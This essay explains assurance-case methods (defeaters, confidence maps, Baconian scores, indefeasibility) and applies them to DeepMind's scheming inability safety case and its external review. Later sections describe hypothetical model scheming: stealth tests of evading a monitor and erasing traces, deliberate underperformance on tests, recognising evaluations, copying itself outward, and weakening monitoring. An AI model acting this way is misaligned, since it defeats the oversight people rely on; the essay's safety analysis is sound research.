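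Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, used eliminative induction to counter this habit. Developers list the reasons why an assurance case's claim might be false and try to remove them. Their confidence in the claim depends on how many they have removed.

### Mapping the doubts

A reason for doubt is called a *defeater*, and there are three kinds. Suppose someone argues that a program is reliable because it passed 3,000 tests. A crash report from a customer would be a *rebutting* defeater, which contradicts the claim. The discovery that the testers had run an old version would be an *undermining* defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence. The discovery that the tests were nothing like real use would be an *undercutting* defeater, which casts doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound.

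In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) draw these doubts in a *confidence map*, a diagram that connects each claim to its evidence, the doubts about it and the rules of inference it relies on. In the map, a passed test adds no support for a claim until someone has identified which doubt it removes.

Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs of people using the keypad showed no errors. Each piece of evidence answers a general doubt, but more specific doubts take its place:

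| Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed a design that is not the current one | undermining | eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | undercutting | eliminated |
| The logs were inaccurate | undermining | eliminated |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | undercutting | eliminated |
| The users were not typical | undercutting | remains |
| The conditions of use were not typical | undercutting | remains |

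Four of the six doubts are gone, so the claim scores 4|6, read as "four out of six". Goodenough and colleagues call this a *Baconian probability*, after Francis Bacon. It is not a fraction, so 4|6 can't be reduced to 2|3, and it doesn't mean the claim is two-thirds likely to be true. The researchers are more interested in the two remaining doubts, because these show what to do next. For this device, that might mean watching tired nurses use the keypad on a night shift.

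### Whether the list is complete

The claim about markings supports a broader claim that the device's makers have dealt with all entry errors caused by the keypad's design. The map lists three such errors: a user presses two keys at once, different users read the markings differently, or one press registers twice. The argument then relies on the rule that dealing with every *identified* design error means dealing with the errors that the design causes. Goodenough and colleagues attach an undercutting defeater to this rule: someone may have missed a design error.

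This again requires a bounded set of alternatives. Suppose the keypad drops a digit when someone types quickly. Removing all three listed errors would not fix this fault, and the map would look the same whether or not the fault existed. Diemert and colleagues accept that listing doubts only changes the question from whether the subclaims are enough to whether the list of doubts is complete. They suggest answering it with a further argument, for example that experienced people searched for failures using a systematic method. Some doubt will remain, and they recommend telling the people who rely on the system about it.

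A poor search for doubts can even produce a better score. An analyst who thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores 3|3, which counts as total confidence. A colleague who thinks of 20 and removes 18 has two doubts left and seems less confident, but probably knows far more about the keypad.

Goodenough and colleagues admit in their 2012 report that nobody can identify every defeater, since people may use a system in ways that no one had imagined. Their practical rule is to stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. This works fairly well for keypads, because engineers have learned over decades which doubts matter. The rule is much less reliable for a new kind of system, where a doubt may seem implausible only because nobody has seen that failure yet.

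### What the score can't measure

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the idea of scoring support as i|n, though his version had stricter conditions. The NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) explains these conditions with Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch tested whether bees would return to a source of sugar on blue cardboard, and varied its shape, smell and other features to rule out other explanations. Cohen would order such variations, starting with those most likely to refute the hypothesis, and have each test include all the earlier variations. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore also passed the third. Repeating a test can expose a mistake, but it can't raise the score, which requires a new kind of circumstance.

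Cohen's scores are *ordinal*. Like finishing positions in a race, they show which hypothesis is ahead but not by how much, so adding or averaging them is meaningless. They also apply only to hypotheses that face the same series of tests. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering and counted eliminated defeaters instead, which treats every doubt as equally important. Graydon objects that doubts obviously differ in importance. One doubt might be that the testers tested the wrong version of the software, and another that a random memory error altered their report while someone was typing it, yet removing either adds one to the score.

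One of the team's own examples, which Graydon reproduces, shows how large the difference can be. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 4,603 random tests without a failure. The map splits this requirement into two doubts, one about the first 4,100 tests and one about the other 503. Removing either doubt alone would score 1|2, but passing 4,100 tests gives 98.3% confidence, while passing 503 gives only 39.5%.

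Goodenough and colleagues had already argued that a sensible developer wouldn't pad the list with trivial doubts. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. In another example from Goodenough's team, the same gap in testing scores 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code. The team had warned against comparing such scores directly. In 2016 Graydon knew of no published study showing that the scores helped anyone make better decisions, or that any benefit outweighed the harm of misleading scores. His criticism is a good reason to drop the scores, but the map is still useful without them.

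An example from air traffic control does not use the counts. Diemert and colleagues based it on their experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for a system it delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code so the software can identify it. If two aircraft share a code, the software could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The safety case therefore needs an argument that controllers and software will detect and resolve duplicates within a tolerable number of seconds.

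The evidence for detection consists of software tests, simulations and historical data. One doubt is that the simulations may not cover enough operating conditions. In the example, nobody has yet analysed whether they cover the known hazardous scenarios, so the engineers have only low confidence that this doubt is resolved. This prevents them from claiming high confidence that the system detects duplicates in time. The map shows which analysis is missing. However, Diemert and colleagues illustrate the method without comparing it with another, so their example doesn't show that the method finds more faults.

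### Indefeasibility

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes a stricter standard from the theory of knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is true and has a reason behind it, but the person would give up that reason on learning that the clock had stopped. A belief is *indefeasible* if no new information would make us withdraw it or, more realistically, if we can't imagine any that would.

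For Rushby, 18 doubts removed out of 20 is not a high score, because the case is unfinished until its authors have answered every credible doubt, reduced the incompleteness of their evidence to an acceptable level, or restricted the claim. He also separates two kinds of step in the argument. When a claim rests on other claims, they must logically imply it. When it rests on evidence, someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. One measure he recommends for evidence E and claim C is

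(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)).

When a search finds no failures, the result is stronger evidence that the system has none if the search would have found a larger share of them. The result scores 0.82 as evidence if the search would have found 90% of failures, and 0.05 if it would have found 10%. For failures the search can't reach, the score is zero.

Rushby also distinguishes doubts that more of the same evidence can reduce from doubts that remove the basis for the evidence. More tests can address the worry that there were too few, but not the worry that the testers ran the wrong version or that the judge of the outputs was faulty. Evaluation awareness raises a doubt of the second, more serious kind.

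Rushby addresses doubts that nobody has thought of by making completeness an explicit claim with its own evidence. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each hazard must also argue that the engineers found all the hazards, and show how they searched and how well that method has worked before. This doesn't prove that the list of hazards is complete, but it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

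Rushby acknowledges that the approach requires people to be able to know and enumerate the possibilities. He thinks designers of conventional aircraft can meet this condition, partly by making conservative choices. It is harder to meet for self-driving cars, because their machine-learning software is opaque and other road users behave unpredictably. He suggests collecting and assessing some of the evidence while such systems are running.

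### Arguing that a model can't do harm

The same difficulty affects language models. Traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour changes with prompts, tools and further training.

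An *inability argument* is that a model couldn't cause a particular harm even if it tried, so there is no need to predict how it will choose to behave. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, contrast this with a *control* argument, in which safeguards contain a model that could do harm, and a *trustworthiness* argument, in which people can rely on such a model not to do harm. They examined part of an inability argument about cyberattacks. It had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each.

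In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't intend. They applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for use inside the company. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans, and would also need basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances such as how people are running and overseeing it.
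- The model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of both.

If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, showing that it lacks either one is enough. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of having each ability, independently of the other. The probability that it has both is then 4%. But if either ability alone could lead to severe harm, what matters is the probability that it has at least one, which is 36%. The chances may also not be independent, because a model that deliberately did badly on one set of tests might do the same on the other.

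### What the external review found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for defeaters in this argument. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and making its tests public, but concluded that the evidence only weakly supported the claims that mattered for deployment.

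DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The others involved repairing a tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. A model could fail these for lack of persistence or skill with tools, even if it understood its situation. Each test also ran mostly within a single session, so the suite would not detect awareness that a model builds up across sessions through stored notes.

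The five stealth tests were more varied, but the reviewers thought only two gave meaningful support. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and remove the traces, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. In another test, models succeeded in pushing people towards a bad decision without being detected 35% to 56% of the time, which counts slightly against DeepMind's conclusion.

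The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure involved skilled concealment. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's outage may have cost the United Kingdom alone about $2 billion. These accidents show that one accepted change can cause severe harm despite ordinary oversight, though not that a scheming model could succeed without stealth. DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It didn't mention scheming, so it was broad enough to cover harm from such a change.

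DeepMind clarified what it meant by this claim before the review began, and could comment on a draft. Its paper had already raised several of the same doubts: that the tests might be too specific, that the model might have underperformed deliberately, and that AI agents might act too quickly for people to oversee. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that general inability arguments about misalignment will stop working before models become dangerous in specific ways, because models will pass the general tests first, so it says developers can't ultimately rely on these arguments alone. The disagreement is mainly about what the case was for. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision.

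### Whether 10^-9 is the right comparison

The reviewers also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of about 10^-9, and that no known method can demonstrate such a low probability by black-box testing alone. Butler and Finelli's calculations support the point about testing. But the 10^-9 figure from aviation is a rate per flying hour, derived from the size and lifetime of a fleet, and the equivalent for an AI model depends on how much people use it.

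Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance of severe harm from four months of internal use, and the risk per hour is constant. If one copy of the model runs continuously, its rate of severe harm can be at most about 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour. If 10,000 copies run continuously, the limit for each copy is about 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour, which is stricter than the aviation figure.

By the rule of three, testing the less demanding target would take about 880,000 hours without a failure, which 10,000 copies of the model could complete in under four days. But those hours would show very little if the model recognised the tests or waited for a better opportunity. These doubts are more fundamental to DeepMind's argument than how strict the target is.

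Aviation doesn't reach 10^-9 by testing either. Rushby gives an account of how it does, based on work by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. Let q be the assessor's confidence that the software has no faults at all, and p its chance of failing on each flight if it does have faults. The probability of n flights without a failure is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

This never falls below q, however large n is. If the evidence from development justifies a q of 0.9, the assessor needs a record of use only to cover the remaining 10%. Rushby considers the result good enough for certification when that record includes at least a tenth of all the flights the aircraft type will ever make. The record can grow in stages, as with confidence bootstrapping.

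An inability claim resembles the claim that software has no faults, because it denies that the model has the ability. DeepMind might therefore need to justify a figure like 90% rather than a rate of 10^-9. But aviation has a track record to support its figure. As of 2020, according to Rushby, no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software developed to the industry's most demanding standard. He treats the Boeing 737 Max crashes as failures of the requirements given to the software. Developers of language models have no comparable record of inability arguments that held up. The formula also assumes that a faulty system fails at random, so a scheming model that was waiting for a chance to misbehave could build up a perfect record.

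The aviation comparison is therefore useful mainly for its method, which combines evidence about how engineers built a system with experience of using it. It gives no reason to think that more behavioural tests could certify a system on their own.

### Narrowing the claim

Authors who can't remove a doubt can sometimes restrict the claim so that the doubt no longer applies. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a trade-off between how strong a claim a developer makes and how confident the developer can be in it. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either limit its claim to harm through scheming in a defined setting or add arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

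"Internal deployment" doesn't define a setting precisely enough. It could mean a few research teams, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Android, Chrome and cloud services. A narrower claim would state the model version, who may use it, for which tasks, with which tools and under what supervision. For example, it might cover 50 engineers using a coding agent for three months, with no internet access, no memory between sessions and no permission to release code.

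These limits reduce the number of ways a bad output could cause harm. If the agent can't reach the internet, the safety argument no longer has to rule out every method by which the agent might copy itself to an outside server. It still has to show that the block works, but that is a smaller, better-defined claim that engineers may be able to test thoroughly or even prove. The limits hardly reduce the number of possible inputs, since one engineer can still paste in a million tokens of text, and they don't reveal anything about the model's goals.

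Part of the inability argument then becomes a control argument, because the safeguards now prevent harms that the model might otherwise cause. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write some of the robots' software. Adapting DeepMind's argument to this one use led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They note that a real company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers don't currently provide.

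A time limit helps because models and their tools change. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors to its models within four months. But developers are trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which make models more useful but could also make them better at scheming. A new tool could invalidate the argument within a week. The reviewers therefore want the case to list the events that would require a new assessment, such as an update, wider access or a jump in test results.

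Some harms outlast any such limit. A model might weaken a monitoring program during its three months of use, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Code that the robot company's agent writes may still be running in factories after the safety case expires, so the company has to check that code even if it stops using the agent on the last day.
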